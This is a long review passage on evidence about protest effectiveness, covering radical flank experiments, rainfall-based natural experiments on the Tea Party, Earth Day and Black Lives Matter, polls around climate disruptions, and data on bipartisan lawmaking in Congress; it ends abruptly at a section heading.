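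The climate experiment varied its description of a group called Climate Action Today. Some participants read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members held marches and teach-ins in some versions, while in others they vandalized fossil fuel companies' property and pelted employees' cars with stones and bottles.

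In the animal rights experiment, average support for the group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale when it used radical tactics. The drop was larger, from 4.46 to 2.53, when the group had a radical agenda of ending all human use of animal products. A moderate agenda seems to protect a group's popularity at least as well as moderate tactics do, although this depends on how extreme the researchers made the radical agenda and tactics.

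When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more and supported it more. In the climate experiment, they also said they were more willing to attend an event or sign a petition for the moderates. These gains did not depend on which party participants supported.

A radical agenda did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it says, because groups write their agendas to make a good impression. If that is right, an organization that makes radical demands politely will lose support for itself and do little for its moderate allies.

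Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested the same question independently, before the results of Simpson and colleagues were out. They wrote newspaper articles about two protest groups and varied whether both were peaceful, both violent, or one of each. This let them compare a peaceful group's popularity when its ally was violent and when its ally was peaceful, and make the same comparison for a violent group.

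The 485 participants in the British study read about a campaign against a university that was cutting back on sustainable food. The violent protesters harassed people for eating meat, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration. The 455 participants in the American study read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. The violent protesters there rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed equipment at a construction site.

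The table shows average support for the moderate group in all four experiments. For Simpson and colleagues, *d* is the difference between averages divided by the spread of answers.

| Experiment | Scale | Moderates beside a peaceful group | Moderates beside a group with radical tactics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 7 points | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 100 points | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
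| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 7 points | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 7 points | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 |

The gain in the American study by Dasch and colleagues was about as large as the gains that Simpson and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant. With roughly 150 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is above about 0.3. The British result is unusual because it is more than three times the size of the others.

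Support for the radicals also differed between the two studies. In the American study, the violent group had much less support when its allies were peaceful than when the whole movement was violent (*d* = 0.54). In the British study, the difference was small and not significant. Dasch and colleagues suggest this may be because the article American participants read said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, while the British article did not mention a split. People who already sympathized with the environmental cause also reacted more strongly to tactics than people who did not.

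Both teams had participants read about the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easy to see and so favors the moderates. Simpson and colleagues warn that with more time in between, people might let their dislike of the radicals spread to the moderates. They add that opponents of a real movement can try to persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

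The largest test, the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read about a peaceful march, others read about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure, and a control group read about none of these. The researchers, who had registered their plan in advance, found no evidence that the extreme actions raised support for a more moderate climate group.

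Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If the researchers divided their sample equally among the five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of the size Simpson and colleagues found about 98 percent of the time. The French may react differently from Americans, or the tactics may have been too mild to create a contrast, since three of the four actions involved no damage. The gain may also appear only when participants read descriptions written to make the two groups easy to compare.

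Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the wider research on radical flanks in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, they concluded that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates. Many of the studies found gains, but a loss seemed more likely when radicals used violence. They also concluded that moderates can benefit even when people dislike the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and do not think the radicals have crossed a moral line.

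The finding about violence fits poorly with the experiments of Simpson and colleagues, in which radicals who threw stones helped the moderates. The results may differ because politicians outside the laboratory can demand that moderates answer for the violence. Moderates do sometimes gain outside the laboratory, however. A survey before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway linked awareness of that group to stronger support for Friends of the Earth.

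### Disliking the protesters, supporting the policy

A campaign group can become unpopular without harming its cause. People can be furious at someone who blocked their road and still want the government to do what that person asks. Several newer experiments have measured support for the group and support for its cause separately.

Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and his colleagues ran two survey experiments on protest tactics, which Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes. The participants were 178 Australian psychology students in one and a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain in the other. They read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed paint on it. The protest took place at either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a retail site (a shopping center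 or department store).

In both experiments, people judged the disruptive activists more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less, as Feinberg and colleagues would predict. In the British experiment, which also included detailed questions about climate change, people who had read about the disruptive protest were more concerned about the climate and had stronger intentions to act than those who had read about the rally. Nylund found no sign of reduced support for climate action. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether activists had targeted the oil company or the shoppers.

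Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, used two surveys and two survey experiments in Germany. People who read about ordinary demonstrations had more sympathy for the climate movement than a control group. Reading about blockades or symbolic attacks on works of art reduced sympathy, mainly among people on the left; people on the right had little to begin with. The blockades and art attacks had no effect on support for the protesters' policies.

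That result is only partly reassuring for activists, because the blockades in the German experiments neither reduced nor increased support for the policies. A group that hopes to win a law by changing public opinion wastes its effort on such a tactic, and it also loses sympathizers who might have donated or joined.

In the French preprint, by contrast, people who read about extreme actions were less willing than the control group to support policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the action, the more support fell. Feinberg and colleagues had already found less support for the central cause in five of their six experiments, though mostly on other issues.

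Differences in sample size may partly explain the disagreement. Suppose that reading about a blockade slightly lowers support for climate policy, with a *d* of 0.1. An experiment that splits 511 people into two equal groups would detect that drop about one time in five. With 1,600 people in each group, as in the French survey, the chance would be about four in five. So Nylund's finding of no harm is compatible with a small amount of harm, which could still matter in a close vote.

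Sample size can't explain why concern about climate change rose in Britain. But people can be concerned about climate change without supporting a particular tax. A blockade might remind them that the problem is serious and also make them less likely to vote for what the protesters want. Nylund suggests that so many people now see climate change as urgent that support for action survives dislike of the activists. If so, support for a less familiar cause may not survive as well. The French result suggests that even support for climate policy may be somewhat vulnerable.

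The effect of protest also depends on people's prior views, though not always in the same way. In Germany, confrontational protest lost sympathy mainly on the left. *Does Climate Protest Work*, an American study, found that civil disobedience had a positive effect among the Democrats most certain that humans are changing the climate. It found no effect among Republicans and no backlash in any group.

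Protesters' cause also affects how people judge their tactics. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem ran a survey experiment in the Netherlands in which movements for and against environmental measures took the same protest action. Respondents supported the action more when the movement against the measures took it. Most of the newer experiments are about climate change, so their results may not apply to causes with different opponents and a different reputation.

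### Attention

Researchers give every participant in these experiments a description of a protest, but in real life most people never hear of most marches. James Ozden has criticized *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020) on these grounds. He argues that showing everyone a protest removes the main advantage of a radical one, which is that far more people see it.

Suppose a march reaches 1 percent of the population and wins over 3 in every 100 people it reaches, while a blockade reaches 30 percent and wins over 1 in 100. The blockade would win over 0.3 percent of the population, ten times the march's 0.03 percent. A survey experiment would still rank the march first, because it compares only people who have read about one or the other.

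The argument holds only if each view of the blockade does at least a little good. If the blockade instead drives away 1 in every 100 people it reaches, reaching more people makes things worse. The French and German experiments, which had control groups, suggest that blockades do lower support for the protesters, so wide coverage would multiply the loss. Concern about the climate rose in Nylund's British experiment, and wide coverage would multiply that gain. Whether publicity is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the campaigners need support for themselves or concern about the climate.

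A study by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt found that disruptive climate protest raises awareness but also causes backlash. She told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that peaceful activism causes no backlash but "barely gets any attention", even when large numbers take part.

In *Blocking Roads Blocs Support*, Milosav, Klüver and Unan ran an experiment with 11,605 people in Germany that varied several features of a climate protest at once, including how disruptive it was. More disruption lowered both support for the protest and the importance people gave to climate change. This result conflicts with the rise in concern in Britain, and the German sample was more than twenty times as large.

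### Time, news coverage and people in power

Opinions that change after people read a page of text may change back within days, and Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues limit their conclusion about policy support to the short run. A single description also can't show how people would respond to repeated protests. A campaign that blocks roads every week might exhaust people's patience, or people might get used to it and start discussing the demand.

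The descriptions in these experiments are also more neutral than most news. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier experiments found a radical flank effect with neutral accounts, while real coverage of climate activists is often judgmental. According to a University of Hamburg summary, Hendrik Meyer and colleagues found that German journalists usually connected Fridays for Future, which holds marches, with its political goals, but covered Last Generation, which blocked roads, mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Someone who learned about a blockade from those reports might hear less about its purpose and think worse of it than a participant in an experiment would.

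Surveys of the public also don't measure how much pressure a protest puts on its target. A blockade that costs a company money every day may win concessions even if the public strongly dislikes the tactic. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that movements can win by directly pressuring institutions and governments, and they studied public support because they consider it another important route to change.

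Leuschner (2024) ran an experiment with 1,003 local politicians in Belgium, using scenarios that varied how peaceful and how large a protest was, and whether politicians could readily act on its demand. Peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions. Large protests mostly affected just the party's agenda. Moderate disruption still prompted left-wing politicians, who saw the protesters as their own voters, to listen. Making the demand more practical had no effect, which is surprising because advocates of quiet work highly value proposals that officials can use. The protests were hypothetical, though, and politicians may react differently to real ones.

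### The missing comparison with quiet work

Almost none of these experiments compares protest with quiet cooperation. The comparison group usually reads about a moderate protest or no protest. The groups that read about no protest come closest to testing quiet work, because the public doesn't see discreet negotiation either. On that basis, the German experiments suggest that people who work quietly miss the sympathy an ordinary demonstration would have earned but avoid the dislike a blockade would have caused.

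In a climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group lobbied state and national governments, held demonstrations and sponsored petitions. Support for it rose when another group used radical tactics, so an organization that does some insider work might benefit from having radical allies. But participants knew about the lobbying only because the researchers told them, and the experiment did not test its effect separately from that of the group's public activities.

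Leuschner surveyed politicians, who were the right people to ask about quiet cooperation. But the scenarios described only protests, so the study doesn't show how the politicians would have responded to the same demand in a private letter.

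## Natural experiments and before-and-after surveys of real protests

A survey experiment can show that reading about a blockade annoys people that afternoon, but not whether a rally in Ohio changes an election eighteen months later. Researchers can't choose which counties have protests, so some economists and political scientists have studied differences in crowd size caused by the weather. Others have used polls that were already under way when a protest began, comparing the answers people gave before and after it started.

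### How rain can replace a coin toss

Suppose organizers plan rallies in many similar counties for the same day, and it rains in some of them. On average, 80 fewer people turn up in the rainy counties than in the dry ones. At the next election, the party the protesters favor gets an average of 1,000 fewer votes in the rainy counties. Because where it rained did not depend on the counties' politics, a researcher can attribute the difference in votes to the difference in protest size. That makes 1,000 ÷ 80, or 12.5 votes per protester. Each protester has only one vote, so if the figure is right, most of the effect came from other people whom the protesters recruited, persuaded or reminded to vote.

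Researchers can check that rain keeps people at home, and they compare counties with the same usual chance of rain. It is much harder to check that rain affected later votes only by shrinking the crowd. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain at the Tea Party rallies may also have discouraged the people who came and made reporters less inclined to cover the events.

In the invented example, suppose that 400 of the 1,000 lost votes disappeared because television crews skipped the wet rallies, whatever the size of the crowd. The missing protesters then account for only 600 votes, or 7.5 each. The full 1,000 still measures how many votes the movement lost when rain spoiled a rally, but dividing it by the number of missing protesters would overstate the effect of one more person in the crowd.

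Estimates of votes per protester also depend heavily on which crowd count is used. Madestam and colleagues had three sources for attendance, which often disagreed. Rain cut attendance by 96 people per county when they averaged the sources, and by 190 when they took the highest count. Using the highest count divides the same lost votes among about twice as many absent protesters, which roughly halves the estimated effect of each one.

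A placebo test checks whether rainfall on the day of the rally reflects some other difference between counties. The researcher repeats the calculation with rainfall on days when nobody protested. If rain on another April day predicts the election just as well, the wet and dry counties must have differed in some way unrelated to the rally.

### A day that built a movement

Rain roughly halved attendance at the 2009 Tax Day rallies. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.5 percentage points lower in counties where it had rained on the rallies. This came to about 12.6 votes per protester.

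The movement's later activity is more informative than the vote total. Counties that stayed dry on Tax Day 2009 had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organizers the next year than rainy counties, and gave about 14 percent more money to one of the movement's political action committees. Their Tax Day rallies in 2010 were about twice as large. Many organizers had been strangers until they met at a rally, and afterward the groups put much of their effort into fundraising, local meetings and dealing directly with politicians. Some of the effect that the rain study attributes to one afternoon of protest therefore came from later work by groups that the protest made possible.

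Representatives from dry districts also voted more conservatively, by about two points on a hundred-point scale, and the difference did not shrink with time. Madestam and colleagues think this counts against the idea that a large crowd merely shows politicians what voters already believe. If that were all it did, politicians in wet districts would soon have learned the same thing from polls and letters, and the gap would have closed.

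In *When do protests affect policy?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) doubted how much the method could prove, because neighboring counties share their weather. A storm system covers hundreds of miles, so he guessed that the 2,758 counties in the study were worth only 5 or 10 independent observations. If a rainy region was moving away from the Republicans for some other reason, treating its counties as separate experiments would make the result look far more certain than it is. He also distrusted the adjustment for usual rainfall, since a wet April day is common in New York but rare in Phoenix.

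Madestam and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their margins of error allowed for correlation between counties in the same state. The placebo dates also help, because rain on other April days comes in the same large patches. Gelman himself thought protests probably matter by drawing likely supporters into politics, which is roughly what the findings on organizers, donations and second-year crowds suggest.

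### Earth Day and the Women's March

Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023) compared places where it rained on April 22, 1970, the first Earth Day, when Americans held environmental events across the country, with places that stayed dry. People surveyed between 1977 and 1993 were somewhat more favorable to environmental spending where the day had been dry. The difference was small and statistically uncertain for the whole population, at 0.9 points, but clearer among those who had been under 20 in 1970, at 1.7 points. Earth Day seems to have influenced children and teenagers more than the adults who were voting at the time.

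The same study found fewer birth defects in the 1980s in places where Earth Day had been dry, apparently because local people had pressed for cleaner air and water. This is one of the very few protest studies to reach the last outcome on the list, a reduction in the problem itself. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects, so the result passes the placebo test. The evidence that pollution fell is weaker. Of five pollutants, only carbon monoxide fell by a statistically significant amount, and two rose slightly. The result calls for some caution because the effect on infants is far easier to detect than the effect on pollution that supposedly caused it.

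Larreboure and González studied the Women's March of January 21, 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. They found that rain did not predict attendance, so they could not use the usual method of estimating a protest's effects from differences in rainfall. If rain barely changes the size of the crowd, that method divides by a number close to zero and can produce almost any answer. Instead, they had a computer search a long list of weather measures for the ones that best predicted attendance. Larger marches went with higher turnout in the 2018 House elections and a larger share of the vote for women, both Democrats and Republicans. This approach is legitimate, but it is more prone to chance findings than using a single measure chosen in advance.

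### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972, some of which turned violent. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. The nonviolent protests also changed how newspapers and members of Congress talked about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers.

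To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent and probably decided the 1968 election in Richard Nixon's favor. Violent protests also drew plenty of attention, but news coverage and political discussion shifted from civil rights to crime and order.

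The two estimates come from different methods and deserve different amounts of trust. The estimate for violent protest relies on variation in rainfall. For peaceful protest, Wasow compared counties with similar income, population and other characteristics, but these counties might still have differed in ways he could not measure. For example, activists may have marched where white opinion was already softening. The range for violent protest is also very wide, from a small loss of white votes for the Democrats to a loss the size of a landslide margin.

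### Black Lives Matter in 2020

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and Black Lives Matter protests against racism and police violence spread across the country. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, concluded that the protests helped elect Joe Biden. *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*, from King's College London, reports that the Democratic vote share gained 1.2 to 1.8 points in counties with protests, compared with similar counties without them.

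PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes a study that followed daily answers from a Gallup panel of 85,106 adults from March to August 2020. Americans near the protests became more conservative at first and more liberal later, so a poll taken in the second week would have made the protests look like a failure.

The rainfall half of this study has a serious problem, though. Klein Teeselink and Melios ran the placebo test on nine other periods, and in six of them rain was a statistically significant predictor of the election result. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, before Floyd's death, had nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that a wet June often follows a wet April, so the earlier rain is partly a proxy for the later rain. That may be so, but the results could equally mean that wet and dry counties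 were already moving apart politically, which is the problem the test is meant to detect.

The county comparison does not depend on rain, so this failure does not affect it. It assumes that counties with and without protests would otherwise have shifted by the same amount, which is a strong assumption for 2020, when the pandemic was hitting cities and small towns at different times. It also measures only the difference between counties. If television pictures of the protests pushed voters toward Trump in places where nobody marched, that shift would appear as a gain for the protests.

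### What two studies can support

In 2025 Michael Dickens, an independent writer on effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good), reviewed this research to find out whether protests work. He excluded laboratory studies and simple correlations, keeping only natural experiments. He concluded with 90 percent confidence that protests work in some settings.

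Dickens discloses an interest in the answer. In 2024 he gave money to PauseAI US, which organizes protests for a pause in AI development, and he writes that he would prefer to find that protests work. Still, his handling of individual studies does not look slanted. He excluded the Black Lives Matter study because it failed a placebo test, published his code and checked the reported numbers for signs of fabrication. He dates the Tea Party result to the 2012 elections instead of those of 2010, but the error does not affect his figures.

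His main estimate is that if an additional 1 percent of a county's population protests, the vote share of the protesters' side rises by about 12 points. But only about 0.16 percent of the population attended the Tax Day rallies, so the estimate implies that they raised it by about 2 points. Nobody has observed the effect of rallies six times as large, and there is no reason to expect the effect to keep growing in proportion to attendance.

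The figure is based on only two studies, one of the Tea Party and one of the Women's March. The first measured votes for Republicans and the second measured votes for women of either party, so it is unclear what their average measures. The estimated gains were about 19 points for the Tea Party and about 10 for the Women's March, each with a wide margin of error. Dickens's model treats nearly all of that difference as noise, and so gives protests almost no chance of backfiring. But two cases provide almost no evidence about how much protests differ from one another, and Dickens warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

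He also supposed that researchers had done two more studies of the same quality, found no effect and never published them. Including those studies lowers the estimate from 12 points to about 6, and it is no longer statistically significant. Adding the Black Lives Matter study instead lowers it to about 8.

His caution about other kinds of protest matters more to anyone planning a protest. Every protest in the pool was large, nationwide and American, and none made demands far outside ordinary politics. A few dozen people making an unfamiliar demand outside an office have little in common with the first Women's March, which drew more than four million people.

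### Fourteen waves of protest

Dickens had to imagine his null results because scholars pick protests that seem important and then test whether they were. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, instead began with nearly every protest in the country. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that logs American demonstrations, recorded about 110,000 events between January 2017 and May 2022. Gethin and Pons sorted most of them by topic, plotted them by month and looked for sudden surges. They found 14 waves of protest for which they also had survey data.

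The 14 protest waves included four Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the 2019 climate strike, protests against Trump's travel ban on several mostly Muslim countries, and the Floyd protests. The smallest wave gathered fewer than 30,000 people in its first two weeks, by the available counts. All 14 leaned left, so the results may not carry over to a conservative movement like the Tea Party.

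For each wave, Gethin and Pons tracked three kinds of outcome. They measured attention through Google searches, about 400,000 tweets and a monthly Gallup question about the country's most important problems. They measured opinions on policy with two very large surveys, one of which interviewed about a thousand Americans every day from July 2019 to January 2021. The daily survey also covered the third kind, which was whether people meant to vote and what they thought of Trump.

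They then compared the country before and after each wave began. But an event like Floyd's death can both set off protests and change people's views directly, so they repeated the comparison for marches that organizers had planned months ahead and that no sudden event had triggered. They also compared counties that had protests with counties that did not.

Tweets and searches on the protesters' topic rose steeply on the day a wave began, then fell back to their old level within two weeks. The share of Americans who named the topic among the country's most important problems also rose, and took three or four months to return to normal. For the planned marches, this rise was about a third as large and lasted a month.

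Averaged over all the waves, the share of liberal answers on the relevant policies rose by only 0.8 points, nearly all of it because of the Floyd protests. Neither the planned marches nor having a protest in one's own county affected policy views. After some of the planned marches, Trump's approval rating rose a little and fewer people said they meant to vote. This might be backlash, but it appeared in only some of the movements and disappeared when Gethin and Pons compared counties, so they give it little weight.

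After Floyd's death, liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationally, and the share of people who would consider voting for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. Two of the Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives drew more people than the Floyd protests but had no effect that the surveys could detect. Gethin and Pons suspect that exceptional news coverage explains the difference, but they cannot rule out that the killing, which millions had watched on video, changed minds on its own. Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman (2021) had found that the liberal shift was no greater in areas with more protest, which is consistent with the killing being the cause.

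In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons added official election results and the bills that politicians proposed and adopted, which are closer than polls to measuring whether problems get solved. The results were much the same as before, with protests having minimal effects on legislation. The Floyd protests were again the exception. They raised support for the Democratic Party and were followed by more legislative activity on racial issues, though such activity can include bills that never pass. Gethin and Pons infer that protest which breaks the rules achieves more than orderly demonstrations. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one of fourteen waves, especially since that wave also differed from the others in its cause, its coverage and its timing during a lockdown.

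They also found that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they become violent. This agrees with Wasow but is milder than the laboratory findings on extreme tactics, in which even a nonviolent blockade can reduce support for a movement. It gives little support to the warning that campaigning will turn people against an issue. Most peaceful marches neither helped nor harmed their cause measurably.

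### Why the answers differ

This study and the rainfall studies reach different results partly because they cover different protests. Black Lives Matter accounted for about 23 percent of American protests in these years and 13 percent of the participants, but much of the recent research is about it. A scholar who studied only that wave would conclude that protest moves elections, though most of the fourteen waves would lead to the opposite conclusion.

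Fame can't be the whole explanation, since the Women's March was as famous as any of them. The Tea Party rallies and Earth Day also each started an organization or a habit, as did the marches of Spain's 15M movement, which occupied city squares in 2011 to protest against corruption and austerity. *From the Street to the Polls* (Casanueva Artís, 2022) used weather to compare Spanish cities and found that those with larger marches voted more for left-wing and anti-corruption parties over the next decade, and less for the far right. Gethin and Pons describe the recent American waves as mostly spontaneous and short of stable leadership. Perhaps a march matters when its participants organize afterwards. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would account for both sets of results.

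Rainfall studies compare wet counties with dry ones, so they can detect only differences between counties. If a march on the evening news changes minds equally in every county, the comparison shows no effect. Local news coverage can also blur the comparison. Nicolas Lagios, Pierre-Guillaume Méon and Ilan Tojerow studied the 2002 French protests against the far-right presidential candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen and found that their effects spread to neighboring places through local media. Rainfall studies may therefore understate a protest's effect. This cannot explain why Gethin and Pons found so little effect, however, because they also looked at the whole country.

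Another possibility is that protests bring supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind. In a county split evenly, with 30,000 voters on each side, a rally that persuades 1,000 more supporters to vote would give its side 50.8 percent of the vote, but a survey of opinion in the county would find no change. The Tea Party figures partly fit this pattern, since dry weather raised the Republican vote without lowering the Democratic one. But Madestam and colleagues also found changes in belief, and Klein Teeselink and Melios argue that the Floyd protests changed minds about race. Turnout also does little to explain away the results of the revised version of Gethin and Pons's study, which used election returns and so would have reflected any extra votes.

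Each study could have missed a small effect, so the table shows the largest change that Gethin and Pons's original county comparison cannot rule out, alongside what other researchers found.

| Outcome | Largest change Gethin and Pons leave possible | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a candidate or party | 3 points | Tea Party, 1.5 points; Black Lives Matter, 1.2 to 1.8 points |
| Turnout | 2 points | Women's March, 0.4 points |
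| Views on policy and politics | 1 point | Tea Party, 4.6 to 6.5 points on several questions |

The studies' results on votes and turnout hardly conflict, because Gethin and Pons's margin of error for counties includes an effect of 1.5 points, which is enough to decide a close election. The comparison is rough, since the rainfall studies compare large rallies with small ones, while Gethin and Pons compare counties with some protest and counties with none.

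The findings do conflict on public opinion. In October 2010, people in districts where the Tea Party rallies had stayed dry were about 6 points more likely to support the movement strongly, and more likely to say that Americans had lost freedom since 2008. In the 2017–2022 data, only the national response to Floyd's death comes close. Either the Tea Party was a very unusual movement or the rainfall method, which relied on a handful of independent storms, exaggerated the difference. Settling this would probably require rainfall studies of many more protests, including unremarkable ones.

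### Disruptive climate protest, before and after

Weather is of little use for studying a small group that blocks a road on a day it chooses, so researchers have mostly compared polls taken before and after such protests.

In *Nature Communications*, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared Germans surveyed a few days before a climate protest with those surveyed a few days after one. The survey runs throughout the year and interviewers did not schedule their work around protests, so chance determined who was interviewed before and who after. Among about 24,500 respondents, concern about climate change was 1.2 points higher afterward. Brehm and Gruhl included both ordinary demonstrations and civil disobedience, and found no group of Germans whose concern fell significantly.

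An increase of 1.2 points means that about 12 people in every thousand changed their answer. That is about the size of the average shift in opinion that Gethin and Pons found in the United States before they set the Floyd protests aside. The study also shares a weakness with their national comparison, because climate groups like to protest on days when the climate is already in the news. The global climate strike of September 20, 2019, for example, fell on the day the German government announced its package of climate measures. The result covers only the days right after a protest, and if concern follows the same pattern as American web searches, the increase may be gone by the end of the month.

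In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a group that wanted Britain to end new oil and gas licenses, climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied the campaign using surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth, a long-established and moderate organization.

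This is the radical flank effect outside the laboratory, and it matches what Simpson and Feinberg's team found when their participants read about two invented groups. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's because the researchers didn't assign people to notice Just Stop Oil. People who began following climate news that month would have heard more about both organizations, and there was a lot of climate news because the United Nations climate summit in Egypt opened the day before the protests began. Ostarek and colleagues therefore describe a link rather than claiming that one caused the other.

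A critic in *Protest movements*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection to British surveys of this kind. Respondents often give the answer they think will look good, or the one they think the pollster wants. This bias would cancel out if it were the same before and after a protest. But a protest may itself make an answer more embarrassing, and then survey responses would change even if people's opinions did not.

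Lagios and his colleagues concluded that the 2002 marches in France against Jean-Marie Le Pen hurt him partly by making it less respectable to vote for him.

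## Records of many laws and many campaigns

Polls and election returns can show that a march changed some minds, but not whether the marchers got the law they wanted. To learn that, researchers collect records of many laws or campaigns and look at which ones succeeded. The best-known collections cover either laws in the US Congress or protest movements and uprisings.

### Quiet laws and famous failures

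In Slow Boring, Bazelon and Yglesias made the case for Secret Congress with a list of examples. Late in Barack Obama's presidency, after years of gridlock, Congress rewrote federal school policy, authorized $305 billion for transportation, overhauled the Department of Veterans Affairs and banned plastic microbeads from beauty products. Under Donald Trump, it tightened the rules on shell companies and money laundering, and in 2020 it funded clean energy research. The first months of Joe Biden's term brought a law on pandemic hate crimes, a new national holiday (Juneteenth) and a bill to upgrade drinking-water systems. All had bipartisan support and got little publicity.

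The famous bills did worse. Congress rejected the 2013 Manchin–Toomey bill on background checks for gun buyers, the Dream Act for immigrants who arrived as children, and the Republican plan to replace Obama's health care law. The famous bills that passed, such as the health care law and Trump's 2017 tax cuts, did so almost entirely on one party's votes.

The pattern has continued since the article was published. West reported in *Congress is busy with under-the-radar bipartisan legislation* that GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, found that important bills kept passing with votes from both parties while the news was full of Republican infighting. Miranda (2026) reported in *Senate clears spending measure, leaves other major bills unfinished* that the Senate passed a spending measure in August 2026 and left for recess with several high-profile bills unresolved.

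Bazelon and Yglesias's list, like most records of quiet work, leaves out the failures. Suppose quiet advocates push 200 proposals and get 20 passed, while public campaigners push 20 and get 4 passed. The quiet advocates would have five times as many laws, even though the campaigners had twice the success rate.

Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. The drinking-water bill had passed only the Senate when the article appeared. Like the Capito–Carper highway bill, it became law only as part of the heavily reported 2021 infrastructure act.

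### How often both parties vote for a law

Frances Lee's work on presidents is more systematic. *Polarization and Presidents* (Mother Jones, 2010) reports her figures for Senate issues on which the two sides had no clear ideological positions. Of these issues, 39 percent ended in party-line votes when the president stayed out, compared with 56 percent when the president took a position.

Presidents may tend to speak up on issues that already divide the parties, though, in which case some of that 17-point gap would have appeared anyway. Mother Jones also asked whether polarization had pushed presidents into taking more public positions. In *Dividers, not uniters*, Lee controlled for the content of the issues and other influences on party voting and still found the parties further apart on the president's agenda. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The figures also count party-line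 votes, not defeats, and a party with enough seats can pass a law on a party-line vote.

Lee and James Curry later studied whether stronger parties had ended compromise. For *Non-Party Government*, they collected the votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016 and looked separately at landmark laws, using a list by the political scientist David Mayhew. If compromise had ended, the minority party's support for new laws should have fallen over those four decades, but it did not. The table compares all new laws with the landmark ones.

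| Measure | All new laws | Landmark laws |
|---|---|---|
| House minority members voting yes | More than 71% in every Congress | 66% on average |
| Laws that most of the House minority opposed | Usually under 15% | 32% on average |
| Laws that most of the Senate minority opposed | Under 16% in most Congresses | 19% on average |
| Laws for which the House majority had enough votes of its own | 85% | 60% |

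Landmark laws drew somewhat less support from the minority, as the Secret Congress theory predicts if important bills attract more attention. But the drop is modest, and on average two-thirds of the House minority voted for major laws. Advocates on either side of the argument can use the last row, which shows that the majority needed help most often on the biggest bills.

These votes cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any bill that became famous, lost its supporters in the other party and died. Curry and Lee partly make up for this with a second dataset that includes failures. They listed 254 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2016, using the leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for favored bills. They used press coverage to judge what became of each one.

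The majority got nothing on 124 of the 254, some of what it wanted on 80 and most of it on 50. Only ten, or 4 percent, were pure party victories, in which the majority got most of what it wanted against the opposition of the other party's members and leaders. They include Obama's health care law and the Dodd–Frank banking act. Most Republicans opposed Dodd–Frank, though it needed a few Republican votes in the Senate.

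This is good evidence that campaigning for one party to win outright is unlikely to succeed, but weaker evidence that prominence is harmful. The 254 priorities were about as visible as bills can be, and half still produced a law. The share that failed entirely did rise over time and was highest in the 2010s, which is consistent with party rivalry increasingly defeating prominent bills. However, Curry and Lee attribute part of that late rise to Republicans quarreling among themselves.

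Cooperation seems to help individual legislators too. According to the Batten School's *Bipartisanship the “secret sauce” for effective lawmaking, despite rising polarization in Congress* (2023), members who attract cosponsors from the other party are more effective lawmakers. These counts show that bills need support from both parties, but they don't show that bills need to avoid publicity, because none of them measured how much attention each bill received.

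### Bills that travel inside other bills

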